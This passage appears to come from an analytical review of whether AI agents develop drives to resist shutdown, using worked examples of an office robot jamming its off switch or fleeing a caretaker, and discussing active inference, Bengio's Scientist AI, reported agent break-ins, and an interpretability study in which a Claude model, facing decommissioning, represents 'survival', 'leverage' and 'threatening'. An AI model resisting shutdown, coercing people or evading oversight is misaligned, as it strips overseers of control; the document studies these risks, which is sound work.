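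G(plan) = −E[ln P(o)] − I(s; o)

I(s; o) is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from its observations. It is 0.69 for the accurate lift display and 0 for the broken one.

A robot that is off learns nothing, so curiosity can be a reason to stay on. The robot with a preference of 0.6 scored 0 for allowing shutdown and 0.33 for blocking it. Suppose the robot will also look at one of two lift displays, one working and one broken, and has no preference about what it sees there. If it blocks the switch, it will have time to reach the working display, but if it allows shutdown, it will see only the broken one before it goes off. It would learn nothing from the broken display, which adds 0.69 to the score for allowing shutdown, while the working display adds nothing to the score for blocking. The scores are now 0.69 and 0.33, and the robot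 picks the lower one, so it blocks shutdown only to find out whether the lift works.

This reason is usually temporary, because the robot has nothing more to learn from the good display after reading it. Curiosity can also give the robot a reason to wait for the caretaker, if it is unsure what the caretaker wants and expects to find out. But a robot in a large and changing building may never run out of things to learn, and curiosity would then always give it a reason to stay on.

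It is less clear that an active inference agent has to be curious. Seth and colleagues write that the information-seeking term arises naturally from the mathematics. But *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, published the same year by three of them (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020), shows that the most natural way to extend free energy into the future produces no such term. Expected free energy has one because its definition subtracts the information gain. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), adds that this kind of exploration requires an objective that matches distributions, and doesn't emerge from one that only seeks likely observations. The feature of the formula that made the robot with a preference of 0.6 accept shutdown can therefore also make an agent curious enough to resist it.

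A designer can leave out the information-seeking term, and the agent will explore less, but some exploration may remain. Torresan and colleagues found this with simulated agents that had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. They trained ten agents of each of four types for 200 episodes. The agents that had only a final goal sometimes rated plans that missed it better than plans that reached it, because they had rarely tried the failing plans and didn't know where those plans led.

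A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the preference gives the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. The agent knows that a good four-step plan will take it through three other tiles before the goal. Each of the first three steps has a risk of 4.61, and the last has a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has no idea where an untried plan leads, it spreads its prediction evenly over all nine tiles. Each step then has a risk of 1.91, for a total of 7.6. The untried plan scores better because a vague prediction is closer to the preference than a confident prediction of the wrong tile.

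Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to try unfamiliar actions. Other parts of the algorithm partly offset it, and most of their agents still reached the goal in most episodes. The same effect could matter for shutdown. A robot that has been switched off many times predicts the result confidently, and the risk is high if being off isn't what it prefers. If the robot has never jammed the switch, it may have only a vague idea of what would happen, and jamming could score better for that reason alone.

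### Empowerment and keeping options open

Curiosity concerns what an agent can learn. Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, concerns how much its actions can influence what it will later observe:

Empowerment = the maximum over P(a) of I(a; o), where I(a; o) = H(o) − H(o | a)

Here a is a sequence of actions starting now, and o is the observation at the end of it. I(a; o) is high when many observations are possible and the agent's actions reliably determine which one occurs. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, because the measure describes what the agent could do rather than what it will do.

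If the office robot can reliably reach any of four rooms, its empowerment is ln 4, or 1.39. If every door leads to the lobby, its empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if the doors open at random, because the robot can't influence which room it ends up in. When the robot is off, it has no actions to choose from, so its empowerment is again 0.

An agent built to maximise empowerment would therefore normally resist being switched off, whatever its task. Adding an empowerment term to an ordinary active inference agent's objective could have the same effect. Suppose that a designer subtracts a multiple of empowerment from G, and that blocking the switch keeps the four rooms within reach while allowing shutdown doesn't. The robot with a preference of 0.6 then blocks the switch if the multiple is more than 0.24.

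Empowerment is less useful for predicting whether an agent will gather resources, because it counts distinguishable observations regardless of whether they are good for anything. If the robot could see a panel on its own casing and set it to any of a thousand patterns, its empowerment would be at least 6.9, far more than four rooms provide. The robot could reach this value without money or allies, and without leaving the corridor.

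It is harder to settle whether ordinary active inference already includes a drive for empowerment. Kiefer argues that active inference and empowerment are closely related. If one removes the preferences from G, minimising it maximises the information that observations carry about hidden states. Kiefer thinks this is much the same as empowerment, because an agent that chooses its actions is choosing how the hidden states will change. Kiefer also cites an earlier claim that empowerment is active inference in the special case where every plan is equally risky. Starting from empowerment alone, Kiefer derives a drive to make observations predictable and a drive to control future states.

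Information gain and empowerment are connected, but an agent can learn without having control. A robot with a good camera may learn a lot while strapped to a trolley that someone else wheels around a building, even though it controls nothing. The information gain in expected free energy (G) measures how much the robot would learn by following one particular plan, whereas empowerment depends on how much the outcomes differ between plans.

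A similar problem affects a proof by Da Costa and colleagues. They show that when several plans maximise reward, an active inference agent chooses the one with the highest entropy of future states, which they describe as keeping the agent's options open. Suppose that all four rooms are equally good, and the robot can either drive to the post room or climb onto a trolley that someone will leave in a random room. Driving has an entropy of 0 because the destination is certain, while the trolley has an entropy of 1.39, so the robot takes the trolley. Its future is more varied, but it has given up control over where it goes. Gallow's agents with random desires had the opposite bias, towards options that leave less to chance.

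Kiefer also discusses agents that maximise the variety of their future actions and states. In experiments, such agents learned to stay alive because the researchers had modelled death as a state in which nothing further happens. Kiefer objects that real death breaks down the boundary between an organism and its surroundings, which increases entropy, so these agents ought to find death attractive unless their model already separates them from their environment. This objection works well for organisms but less well for robots, because switching a robot off doesn't dissolve it. For the robot's planning algorithm, being off is a state with no further actions, so a robot that maximised variety would have a reason to avoid being switched off. In active inference, by contrast, Kiefer attributes the survival instinct to preferences for certain bodily conditions, departures from which have high free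 energy. A designer need not give a robot any such preferences.

In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) makes the much stronger claim that a model of agency accounts for the classical instrumental goals. The model defines an agent as a system that maintains itself through a balance of curiosity and empowerment. A table assigns each goal to one or both of these drives. For example, it lists resource acquisition under empowerment and self-preservation under both.

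The paper contains no experiment, although Kapelko calls this support empirical. Kapelko assigned the goals by inspection and acknowledges that there is no precise list of instrumental goals to check. Both drives are broad enough to describe most useful behaviour after the fact. For example, one can say that the robot seeks empowerment if it hoards batteries, or that it is curious if it ignores them to explore the basement.

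The signs in Kapelko's formula are also a problem. The agent minimises a weighted sum of curiosity and empowerment, but empowerment is higher when the agent has more control, so with a positive weight the agent would give control up. The curiosity term measures prediction error, so minimising it would send the agent back to the dark room, although Kapelko describes curiosity as seeking out situations that the agent predicts badly. Reversing the signs would fix both problems, but it would also change the function whose properties Kapelko goes on to analyse.

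From that analysis, Kapelko concludes that agency is likely to emerge spontaneously when developers train large models. The argument relies partly on estimates of how accurately a network of a given size can approximate a smooth function. These estimates are weak evidence about what training will produce, because a network that can represent a function won't necessarily learn it when trained on some other task.

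### Designing an agent that accepts shutdown

Because an active inference agent's preferences are explicit, a designer can try to make it safe by choosing them well. Torresan and colleagues see this as a way to design goal-directed behaviour transparently. One technique they tested, goal shaping, gives the agent a different preference at each time step. The office robot's designer could use it to make the robot prefer to deliver letters until six and to be off afterwards. The robot would put itself into standby at six even if the caretaker forgot. But if the caretaker came at five, the robot would still prefer to deliver letters, so it might resist.

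Goal shaping also affects what an agent learns. When Torresan and colleagues gave ten agents a strongly preferred tile for every step, all ten reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. But they kept to one route and learned less about the grid than the agents with only a final goal, which eventually found all six successful routes. A robot that has never explored the side corridor is less likely to escape down it, but also less likely to find another way to the canteen when a delivery blocks the usual one.

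A designer could also make the robot unsure whether its work is wanted. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which doesn't use active inference, analyses a robot that allows for error in its estimate of what is valuable. This can give the robot an incentive to let a person switch it off, because the person may know better.

The idea carries over to active inference. Suppose the robot's only preference is that the caretaker should end up satisfied, with a probability of 0.99. It thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the caretaker wants the letters delivered tonight. It expects a 0.95 chance of satisfying the caretaker if it leaves the switch alone, because the caretaker will usually make the right decision. Blocking the switch then scores 0.78 and allowing shutdown scores 0.04, where lower is better, so the robot allows it. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the caretaker wants the letters, the score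 for blocking falls to 0, and the robot leans towards blocking. The robot therefore cooperates only while it trusts the caretaker's judgement more than its own. It might also find some other way to produce the signs of satisfaction it observes.

Leventov tentatively suggests including people in an AI system's Markov blanket, so that it can perceive the world only through them, for example by talking to them. Such a system couldn't jam a switch or hide in a corridor. But if it strongly preferred that the letters arrive and expected to be needed for that, it would still have a reason to talk the caretaker out of switching it off.

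## Predictive processing, living bodies and language models

The designer of an active inference agent can leave survival out of the agent's preferences, but several predictive processing researchers trace an animal's preferences to the need to keep its body alive. Some of them conclude that a machine without a body to keep alive will have no drives of its own. Others who start from the same theory argue that a language model might learn to change the world, because developers train it to reduce prediction error and brains do this partly by changing the world.

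### Predicting a body to keep it alive

Interoception is the sensing of signals from inside the body, such as those about temperature, blood sugar and heart rate. According to predictive processing, the brain handles these signals as it handles sights and sounds, by predicting them and responding to any error in the prediction.

Suppose a person's brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C, but the signals indicate 36°C. The brain could remove the error by lowering its prediction, but if it kept doing this as the person got colder, its predictions would stay accurate until the person died. Instead, the prediction stays near 37°C, and the person shivers, puts on a coat or goes indoors until the signals match the prediction. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls this use of a prediction as a target for action instrumental inference,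 and distinguishes it from epistemic inference, which finds out what is there.

Physiologists use the term allostasis for regulation that anticipates the body's needs, since waiting for errors to appear would often mean reacting too late. For example, blood pressure rises briefly when a person stands up, which prevents fainting. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) describe a range of ways to regulate the body, from reflexes such as sweating to plans such as finding shelter or buying an umbrella. On their account, acting on the world is an extension of metabolic control, so an animal's search for resources is part of the same process that keeps its temperature steady. They also say this process gives the animal its own measure of good and bad outcomes, without an external reward. They conclude that living things have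 needs and goals from the start, while developers usually add goals to AI systems later.

Seth suggests that the experience of being a self also depends partly on the brain's best guesses about the condition of its body. Emotions would then be perceptions of how well the body is doing, which would explain why they feel good or bad. A separate mechanism helps an animal tell its own actions from outside events. As Pezzulo and colleagues explain, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to its sensory systems, which use it to cancel the sensations the movement should cause. Any sensation that remains probably has an outside cause.

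In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth adds that the drive to stay alive extends to single cells. He cites the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism. If so, some of what looks like information processing is also a cell maintaining itself, and copying the processing into software would not reproduce that maintenance.

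### Machines with nothing at stake

Seth's main subject is consciousness. He thinks a machine would probably have to be alive in some sense to be conscious, and acknowledges that this is a minority view. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Seth is more tentative about agency, but suggests that AI agents and robots might have only a weak form of it, because their goals come from outside them.

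The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, makes the much stronger claim that a program's goals always come from outside, even when a programmer sets them indirectly through training data, and that it always acts on somebody else's behalf. He begins with the fact that a living cell manufactures itself. Its enzymes help to build its other parts, which help to make more enzymes. The cell has to keep using energy to do this or it will fall apart, so its primary goal is to continue existing, and nobody had to give it that goal. A program, by contrast, uses no energy to persist, and someone can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works.

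Jaeger concludes that machines have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves and that no algorithm can be an agent in the biological sense. He thinks an AI system with general intelligence is extremely unlikely to escape human control and pursue its own goals. If anyone creates artificial general intelligence, he expects it to come from a biology laboratory.

Jaeger also argues that algorithms will remain less capable than people fear. Organisms live in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce or misleading and most problems are poorly defined. An animal has to work out what is relevant before it can solve a problem. He thinks an algorithm can't do this, because it can only search a well-defined set of possibilities, and defining that set requires already knowing what is relevant. Even a bacterium avoids this difficulty, because it has evolved to tell nutrients from toxins.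 If Jaeger is right, a machine might plan very well at chess but do badly at gaining power over people.

Other researchers blame how developers train machines more than what the machines are made of. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, in *Generating meaning*, call today's generative AI "passive" because it learns from data without having to control the effects of its actions. An organism has to use its model to control the effects of its own actions, because its life depends on them. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, write that current models almost always train without intrinsic goals or agency. A model can't choose what to read, ignore or learn next.

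They discuss two other ways to train a system. It could learn by acting, as a digital sports coach might learn from athletes' results which advice works. They warn that systems trained this way might pursue their own goals and would give people fewer opportunities to oversee them. A system could instead learn through continual interaction with people, which they hope would lead it to share human norms from the outset, although hardly anyone has tried this. So on their view, the passivity of today's models gives little assurance that later ones will be passive, because developers could change the training without building anything alive.

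### Planning without stakes

The coffee robot is as much a problem for this argument as for the argument from evolution. The robot needs a goal, a model and a way to compare plans, but not a body that can die. Jaeger is right that its goal comes from outside, but the robot still disables the switch to achieve the goal its owner gave it. He also accepts that algorithms can have purposes, some autonomy and models of the physical world, which are most of what the robot needs.

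Seth's own distinction between consciousness and intelligence supports this reply. He points out that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, so a simulation of a conscious brain might not be conscious. But he also notes that computers do play a version of chess. Intelligence concerns what a system does, so a good enough simulation of intelligence may count as the real thing. Seth includes goal-directed planning in intelligence. Avoiding shutdown is also something a system does. Even if the office robot only mimics an agent that protects itself, it still goes down the side corridor, and the caretaker can't reach the switch.

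Jaeger's argument about capability is harder to dismiss in this way, because a machine that planned badly would pose little danger whatever its goals. But part of it now looks wrong. In 2023, he expected AI algorithms to rely on people to mediate their effect on the world for the foreseeable future. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 carried out their plans themselves. A computer network is a better-defined environment than an office full of people, so the break-in doesn't show that AI systems can handle every ill-defined problem, but it does show that a system doesn't have to be alive to cause harm outside the setting its developers intended.

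A language model could also acquire something like a survival drive from its training text, which was written by people who had bodies and were mostly afraid of dying. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a system that only imitated human goals could be seriously dangerous if it combined superhuman abilities with ordinary human instincts for self-preservation. The drive could therefore originate in living bodies, as Seth and Pezzulo believe, and still appear in a machine without one. But imitation doesn't always have this effect, since the models in Google DeepMind's tests did not resist shutdown even when told that they would cease to exist.

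### Building machines that can be harmed

If animals get their drives from having a vulnerable body, engineers could try to build such a body for a machine. Seth notes that physical robots might need to maintain their energy supply and structure. That would be a real form of bodily regulation, although the robot would not manufacture itself as a cell does. Pezzulo and colleagues trace human empathy and care for others to the systems that regulate the body, and suggest that analogous mechanisms might make robots better at dealing with people.

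*The Problem of Meaning* makes the more abstract proposal that minimising expected free energy would serve as an artificial agent's own standard of success. The information the agent processed would then mean something to it, not only to its users. The paper considers the objection that this might produce only a model of an autonomous agent, and that real autonomy might require a material body. The objection matters a great deal for whether the agent has a point of view but less for whether it seeks power, because an agent that computes the same plans will behave the same way whether or not its autonomy is real.

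The robot's behaviour depends more on what it regulates. Suppose the office robot's only preference is to be in good condition in the morning, with a probability of 0.95. If it stays on all night away from its charger, it has a 0.5 chance of being in good condition, because its battery may run down too far. If the caretaker switches it off, the chance is 0.98. The same calculation as before, with no ambiguity, gives an expected free energy of 0.83 for staying on and 0.01 for being switched off. The robot leans towards letting the caretaker switch it off, because being off protects its body.

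An animal can't do this, because its body decays once its metabolism stops. To give a robot the same reason to stay on, engineers would have to make stopping harmful to it, for example by including living tissue that would die without power. If being switched off left the robot with only a 0.1 chance of being in good condition, the score for being switched off would rise to 2.38, and the robot would tend to stay on.

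Bodily vulnerability would therefore give a robot a reason to recharge and avoid damage, but would give it a reason to resist shutdown only if shutdown damaged it. A robot with both kinds of vulnerability would be harder to manage than the coffee robot, because it would still have a reason to stay on after finishing its work. Any gain in empathy would have to outweigh that difficulty. Seth has a related worry that conscious machines might have interests of their own beyond those their designers gave them. He thinks nobody should set out to build conscious machines.

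### Language models as agents with a missing loop

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that the difference between passive AI and living agents is less fundamental than Pezzulo and colleagues suppose, and may soon mostly disappear. It describes a large language model as an unusual kind of active inference agent.

Kulveit and colleagues compare training to perception. The model receives text and predicts what comes next, and training adjusts it to reduce its errors. Because text describes the world, the model also learns about the world. But its input is much stranger than an animal's. They compare it to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to different speakers in different years. A listener who heard someone draw a sword and threaten heretics would have to consider whether it was history, a fantasy story or a video game. Kulveit and colleagues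 think this kind of input helps explain why language models state falsehoods as facts.

The model's outputs correspond to actions. In the language of Markov blankets, they are active states, and the text the model receives is its sensory states. Each word it produces in a conversation is a tiny action that can affect the world, and therefore what people later write. Kulveit and colleagues give several ways this can happen:

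- People publish the model's text on web pages.
- Users ask the model for plans and carry them out.
- Other software takes the model's text as input and acts on it.
- People learn an idea from the model and begin to think differently.

Suppose thousands of office managers read in a model's output that post usually goes out at six. Some of them adopt that time, their staff mention it online, and the claim becomes more accurate.

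An animal would normally perceive the results of such an action almost at once, but language models in 2023 mostly didn't. Developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and little of what the previous generation had caused entered the training of the next. Kulveit and colleagues regard this missing feedback as the main difference between language models and other active inference agents. They add that successive models would have to be similar enough for a later one to identify with the earlier ones.

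A language model also has nothing like the copy of a motor command that lets an animal cancel the sensory effects of its own movements. Its output becomes part of its input, and Kulveit and colleagues note that nothing distinguishes that output from the rest of the input. They compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences.

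Kulveit and colleagues expect two changes if the loop between a model's outputs and its inputs closes. One is greater self-awareness. A model might learn about itself by seeing what its outputs do, much as someone watching dozens of security camera feeds could find themselves on the screens by waving a hand. The other is a drive to change the world so that it matches the model's predictions more closely. They think this drive could arise purely from minimising prediction error, without any deliberate effort to turn the model into an agent.

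### How far the loop has closed

Kulveit and colleagues predicted three ways a deployed model's actions could influence later training, each giving tighter feedback than the one before. Feedback within a task is different because the model receives the results of its actions but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same.

| Route | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Text that a model wrote ends up in the training data of later models | Happens, but slowly, and mixed with a great deal of human writing |
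| Developers train later versions on users' conversations with the model | Happens at some companies, in batches |
| The model's weights change continuously in response to what users do | Not yet standard |
| An agent sees the results of its actions during a task | Routine |

The last route has gone furthest toward closing the loop. An agent built on a language model can run a command, read the result and use it to choose the next command. The model controlling Palisade's robot dog used this kind of feedback when it reacted to the shutdown button. Kulveit and colleagues had already counted learning from the current conversation and searching the web as minimal versions of the loop, but agents now respond to feedback over much longer tasks.

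Learning from deployment has changed less. In July 2026, Pezzulo and colleagues still listed continual learning as a significant challenge. They wrote that models for robots learn mainly from data that people select, with any interactive stage usually coming later and being much shorter.

Kulveit and colleagues were right that commercial incentives would lead developers to make language models more like agents. Developers did much of this on purpose, by connecting models to tools and rewarding them for completing tasks, so the growth of AI agents is weak evidence that minimising prediction error produces a drive to change the world.

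### Whether training on prediction rewards steering

Developers usually begin by training a language model to reduce its average surprise at a body of text:

Average surprise = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to x_N are the pieces of text in order, and p is the probability the model gave to each piece given the ones before it. Somebody has already written the text, so the model's predictions can't change it. The model's average surprise falls only when its predictions become more accurate, and steering the world would not reduce it.

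This might change if the predictions influenced the text that later models learn from. Suppose a model writes a daily notice forecasting whether a caretaker will start the evening round in the post room or the canteen. The caretaker tends to follow the notice. If it gives the post room a probability of p, the caretaker starts there with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Each month, developers train a new model on the previous month's records, and its forecast matches how often the caretaker started in the post room that month.

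| Model | Forecast for the post room | How often the caretaker starts there | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Second | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Third | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| After many months | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The first model made the caretaker fairly predictable. Each later model fit its training records exactly, but average surprise rose because weaker forecasts left the caretaker's behaviour more varied. A process that rewarded steering would have kept the forecast close to 0.95.

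The slope of average surprise shows why this happens. Let f be the probability that the caretaker starts in the post room. Raising p slightly changes average surprise at this rate:

[(1 − f)/(1 − p) − f/p] + 0.8 × ln[(1 − p)/p]

The part in the first pair of square brackets treats the caretaker's behaviour as fixed. The rest comes from the forecast's influence on the caretaker. At a forecast of 0.86, the first part is 0.60 and the second is −1.45. The total is negative, so a higher forecast would reduce surprise. But ordinary training uses only the first part, which is positive, so it lowers the forecast.

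Retraining more often doesn't change this. A model that learned from the caretaker every evening would still treat that evening's behaviour as given. The tightest feedback loop Kulveit and colleagues describe would make the model respond to its own effects faster, but wouldn't by itself reward the model for choosing them.

The forecasts could still drift towards certainty for other reasons. If the caretaker overreacted to the notice, so that a forecast of 0.6 led to the post room 70% of the time, the next model would forecast 0.7 and the caretaker would go there more often still. The caretaker would become more predictable, as if the models were steering, but the cause would be the caretaker's response to the notice. Models can also influence their successors in ways unrelated to accuracy. For example, if people repost a model's jokes more often than its weather reports, later models' training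 data will contain more of the jokes.

Other kinds of training would reward steering. If developers tried out several models for a month each and kept the one with the lowest average surprise, a model that always forecast 0.95 would beat one that forecast 0.50. Reinforcement learning could have the same effect if it rewarded a model for accurate predictions over many steps, with early outputs influencing later inputs. So Kulveit and colleagues' prediction is plausible for systems that developers select or reward for accuracy measured after the systems' outputs have affected the world, but it doesn't follow from training on prediction alone.

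Even a model that acted to make its predictions come true might have no reason to avoid being shut down. A model that is off receives no text and so makes no prediction errors, much like an agent that avoids surprise by staying in a dark room. The model might resist shutdown if it planned far ahead and scored itself on how well the world matched its predictions even while it was off. It might also resist if training had taught it to predict characters who fight for their lives, and it acted to make those predictions come true. Either possibility requires more than an objective of predicting text accurately.

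### A predictor that does not act

Bengio and colleagues also worry that predictions can influence what they predict, but think designers can prevent this from turning a predictor into an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they propose a system called Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system is meant to explain human behaviour rather than imitate it, so it could study people who fear death without behaving like them.

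Bengio and colleagues would give the system a training objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the real world, to keep it from becoming an agent. Developers wouldn't reward the system for what happened after people read its answers, so this addresses the cases in which training could reward steering. The objective would also have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution, but they cite evidence that current AI systems can become more deceptive with more training.

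Bengio and colleagues would also have the system make predictions about an imagined world in which it either doesn't exist or has no effect. They give the example of an election forecast that influences the result. In the office, the system would forecast where the caretaker would start if nobody had posted a notice. If the caretaker would start in the post room 30% of the time, the notice gives a probability of 0.3. After reading it, the caretaker starts there 34% of the time, so the forecast is slightly too low. But the system can't make its forecast come true by choosing a different one. The error would be larger where people reacted more strongly, and a forecast of the chance of a bank run could be badly wrong if it caused one. For cases like the election, they suggest using a second copy of the system to check whether a prediction would influence the world unethically and, if so, withhold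 it.

These measures limit the predictor's incentives, but people can still act on its answers. Someone could keep asking it which action would make the last nine letters most likely to arrive, and have a robot carry out each answer. When the caretaker came to switch the robot off, the best answer might be to take the side corridor. Together, the robot and predictor would behave like an agent with a goal, even though the predictor had none.

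Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to check the actions that other AI systems propose. It would estimate the probability of various harms and block actions that are too risky. This check would help with the office robot only if someone had listed avoiding the caretaker as a harm and the robot couldn't act without approval.

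## What a global workspace adds to an agent

A predictor with no goals can become part of an agent once someone connects its answers to a robot's actions. Global workspace theory concerns similar connections within a single mind, between the processes that perceive, remember, plan and act. Better connections could make an agent more capable of seeking power, but whether they could also give it a motive to do so is a separate question.

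### From competition to broadcast

The brain's specialised processes produce far more information than the workspace can hold. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) divides the workspace's operation into uptake, broadcast and processing. During uptake, a piece of information is more likely to enter the workspace if its signal is strong, if several processes support it, or if attention boosts it. In Baars's version, it also needs positive feedback from the processes that receive it, or it fades. After broadcast, processing combines and manipulates what the workspace holds, one step at a time.

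The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop an account of how neurons might implement a global workspace. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes its main experimental signature, called ignition. Activity from a strong enough stimulus suddenly grows after about a quarter of a second and spreads to the prefrontal cortex and many other regions. Activity from a weak stimulus dies away in the specialised circuits that detected it. A stimulus exactly at the threshold can produce either result on different trials. The workspace's limited capacity explains why someone absorbed in one task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

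In the office robot, the sight of the caretaker's hand near the switch might have to compete with the sound of a squeaking wheel for access to the workspace. If the sight of the hand wins, the planner can compute a response, but otherwise the robot may be switched off before the planner receives that information.

### Where the goals come from

Whether the planner dodges the hand or waits for it depends on the robot's evaluative process, not on this sequence. In a model that Dehaene and colleagues published in 1998, the workspace is connected to five main kinds of process, which handle perception, long-term memory, attention, evaluation and movement. An engineer could therefore keep a robot's workspace and replace its evaluative process. If that process gives high scores only to delivered letters, the robot goes down the side corridor when it detects the approaching hand, but if it gives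 high scores to doing as the caretaker asks, the robot stops.

Baars proposed that when a goal becomes conscious, it automatically begins to recruit unconscious processes that can carry it out, unless a conflicting conscious goal inhibits it. The workspace therefore gives a goal more influence over behaviour, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. Restraint may depend on the workspace too. If the robot has a rule against avoiding the caretaker, the rule must reach the workspace in time to inhibit the detour.

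### Wider knowledge, longer plans and a self-model

A workspace could still affect power-seeking indirectly, first by changing how well the agent combines what it knows. To escape down the corridor so that it can keep delivering letters, the robot has to know that the caretaker is coming, that the caretaker switches it off on these visits, that it can't deliver letters while off, and that the caretaker can't reach the corridor. If separate processes hold these facts and never share them, none of the processes can infer that escaping down the corridor would let the robot deliver the letters.

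A workspace can also help an agent hold information over time. Dehaene and Naccache cite experiments in which people and animals learn that one stimulus predicts another. They can learn this without conscious access if the two stimuli overlap, but not if a gap of one or two seconds separates them. Planning a whole night, rather than bridging a few seconds, also requires long-term memory. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the workspace also helps keep an agent's picture of its situation coherent, and that an agent whose picture kept changing would struggle to carry out any plan. Longer plans matter here because the bias towards staying on in Turner and colleagues' model disappears when an agent considers only the next state.

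A workspace can also make a self-model available to the planner. Dehaene and Naccache argue that a system needs to monitor itself to route information well, which includes detecting its own errors and judging what it does and doesn't know. A robot could predict that the caretaker will switch off the lights at six but fail to predict that the caretaker will switch it off too. To plan around its own shutdown, it has to represent itself as something that people can switch off.

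All three abilities increase the capacity for power-seeking, but they don't provide a motive for it. Suppose staying on would serve the goals of 10% of office robots, and a workspace raises the chance that one of these robots realises this from 20% to 90%. The share of all robots that dodge the caretaker rises from 2% to 9%. If staying on served none of their goals, the share would be zero with or without a workspace. The same abilities could also make an obedient robot more reliable, because it has to combine a rule, a map and a view of the caretaker to recognise that slipping down the corridor would be disobedient.

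### The J-space in Claude

Researchers at Anthropic have found something like a global workspace in the company's Claude language models, although nobody designed it (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is no longer among the company's strongest models.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it has an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every word or piece of a word. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the parts of this state that the model was in a position to put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. They measured how small changes to the state at one layer affect the state at the last layer, both at the same point in the text and at every later point. They then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

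J = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the state at the chosen layer and h_final the state at the last layer. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendencies. To read a state, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual method of turning its final state into words. This procedure, which they call the Jacobian lens, produces a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. Each word has its own direction in the space of possible states, and the J-space consists of the states that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

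The J-space contained steps in the model's reasoning. When the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared on the lens's list at the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the spider component of the state with one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In similar replacements on 50 two-step questions, the answer changed to match the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

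Gurnee and colleagues also looked for other features of a workspace:

| Feature | What they found |
|---|---|
| Limited capacity | The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's states. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held about six of them at a time. |
| Broadcast | Replacing one concept, such as France with China, changed answers about capitals, languages and continents to match. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the replacement. |
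| Ignition | They fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, its states switched sharply to one country or the other. |
| Use in flexible tasks only | Replacing "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage made it call the passage French, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. |

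In another test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space components at each point in the text. When they did this across enough layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge the sentiment of a passage. Anthropic wrote in its summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which slightly overstates the result. The model did much better at maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate steps from the text.

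Dehaene and Naccache describe a test in which the model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and then had to name a different country. Removing the implied concept from the early part of the J-space made the model fail to avoid it about five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name the concept when asked. The model apparently needed the concept in its workspace to avoid it deliberately. A robot with a rule against disobedience might likewise need to represent disobedience in its workspace to avoid it.

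Anthropic published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses it invited from outside researchers. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. In another response, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some of the model's representations are specially available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream, because different ones might become available through different mechanisms. They also note that the paper doesn't show separate specialised modules of the kind the original theory describes. These doubts matter more for consciousness than for power-seeking. An agent has to bring the relevant facts together to work out that being switched off would leave its letters undelivered, but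 it matters little whether it does so exactly as Baars proposed.

### "Survival" and "shutdown" in the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens in a shutdown test, in which Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to decommission it that day. As it read about the decommissioning, the lens's list included "threat", "survival", "shutdown" and "preservation". Just before its response, the list included "leverage" and "threatening".

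Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the model interpreted the shutdown as a threat to its existence and considered coercion. The words alone do not fully support that interpretation because, as the researchers acknowledge, the lens lists concepts without showing how they fit together. "Survival" could be part of the thought that the model's own survival is at risk, or that this is a story about an AI trying to survive. Similarly, a person reading a murder mystery might have "murder" and "weapon" in mind without planning to kill anyone.

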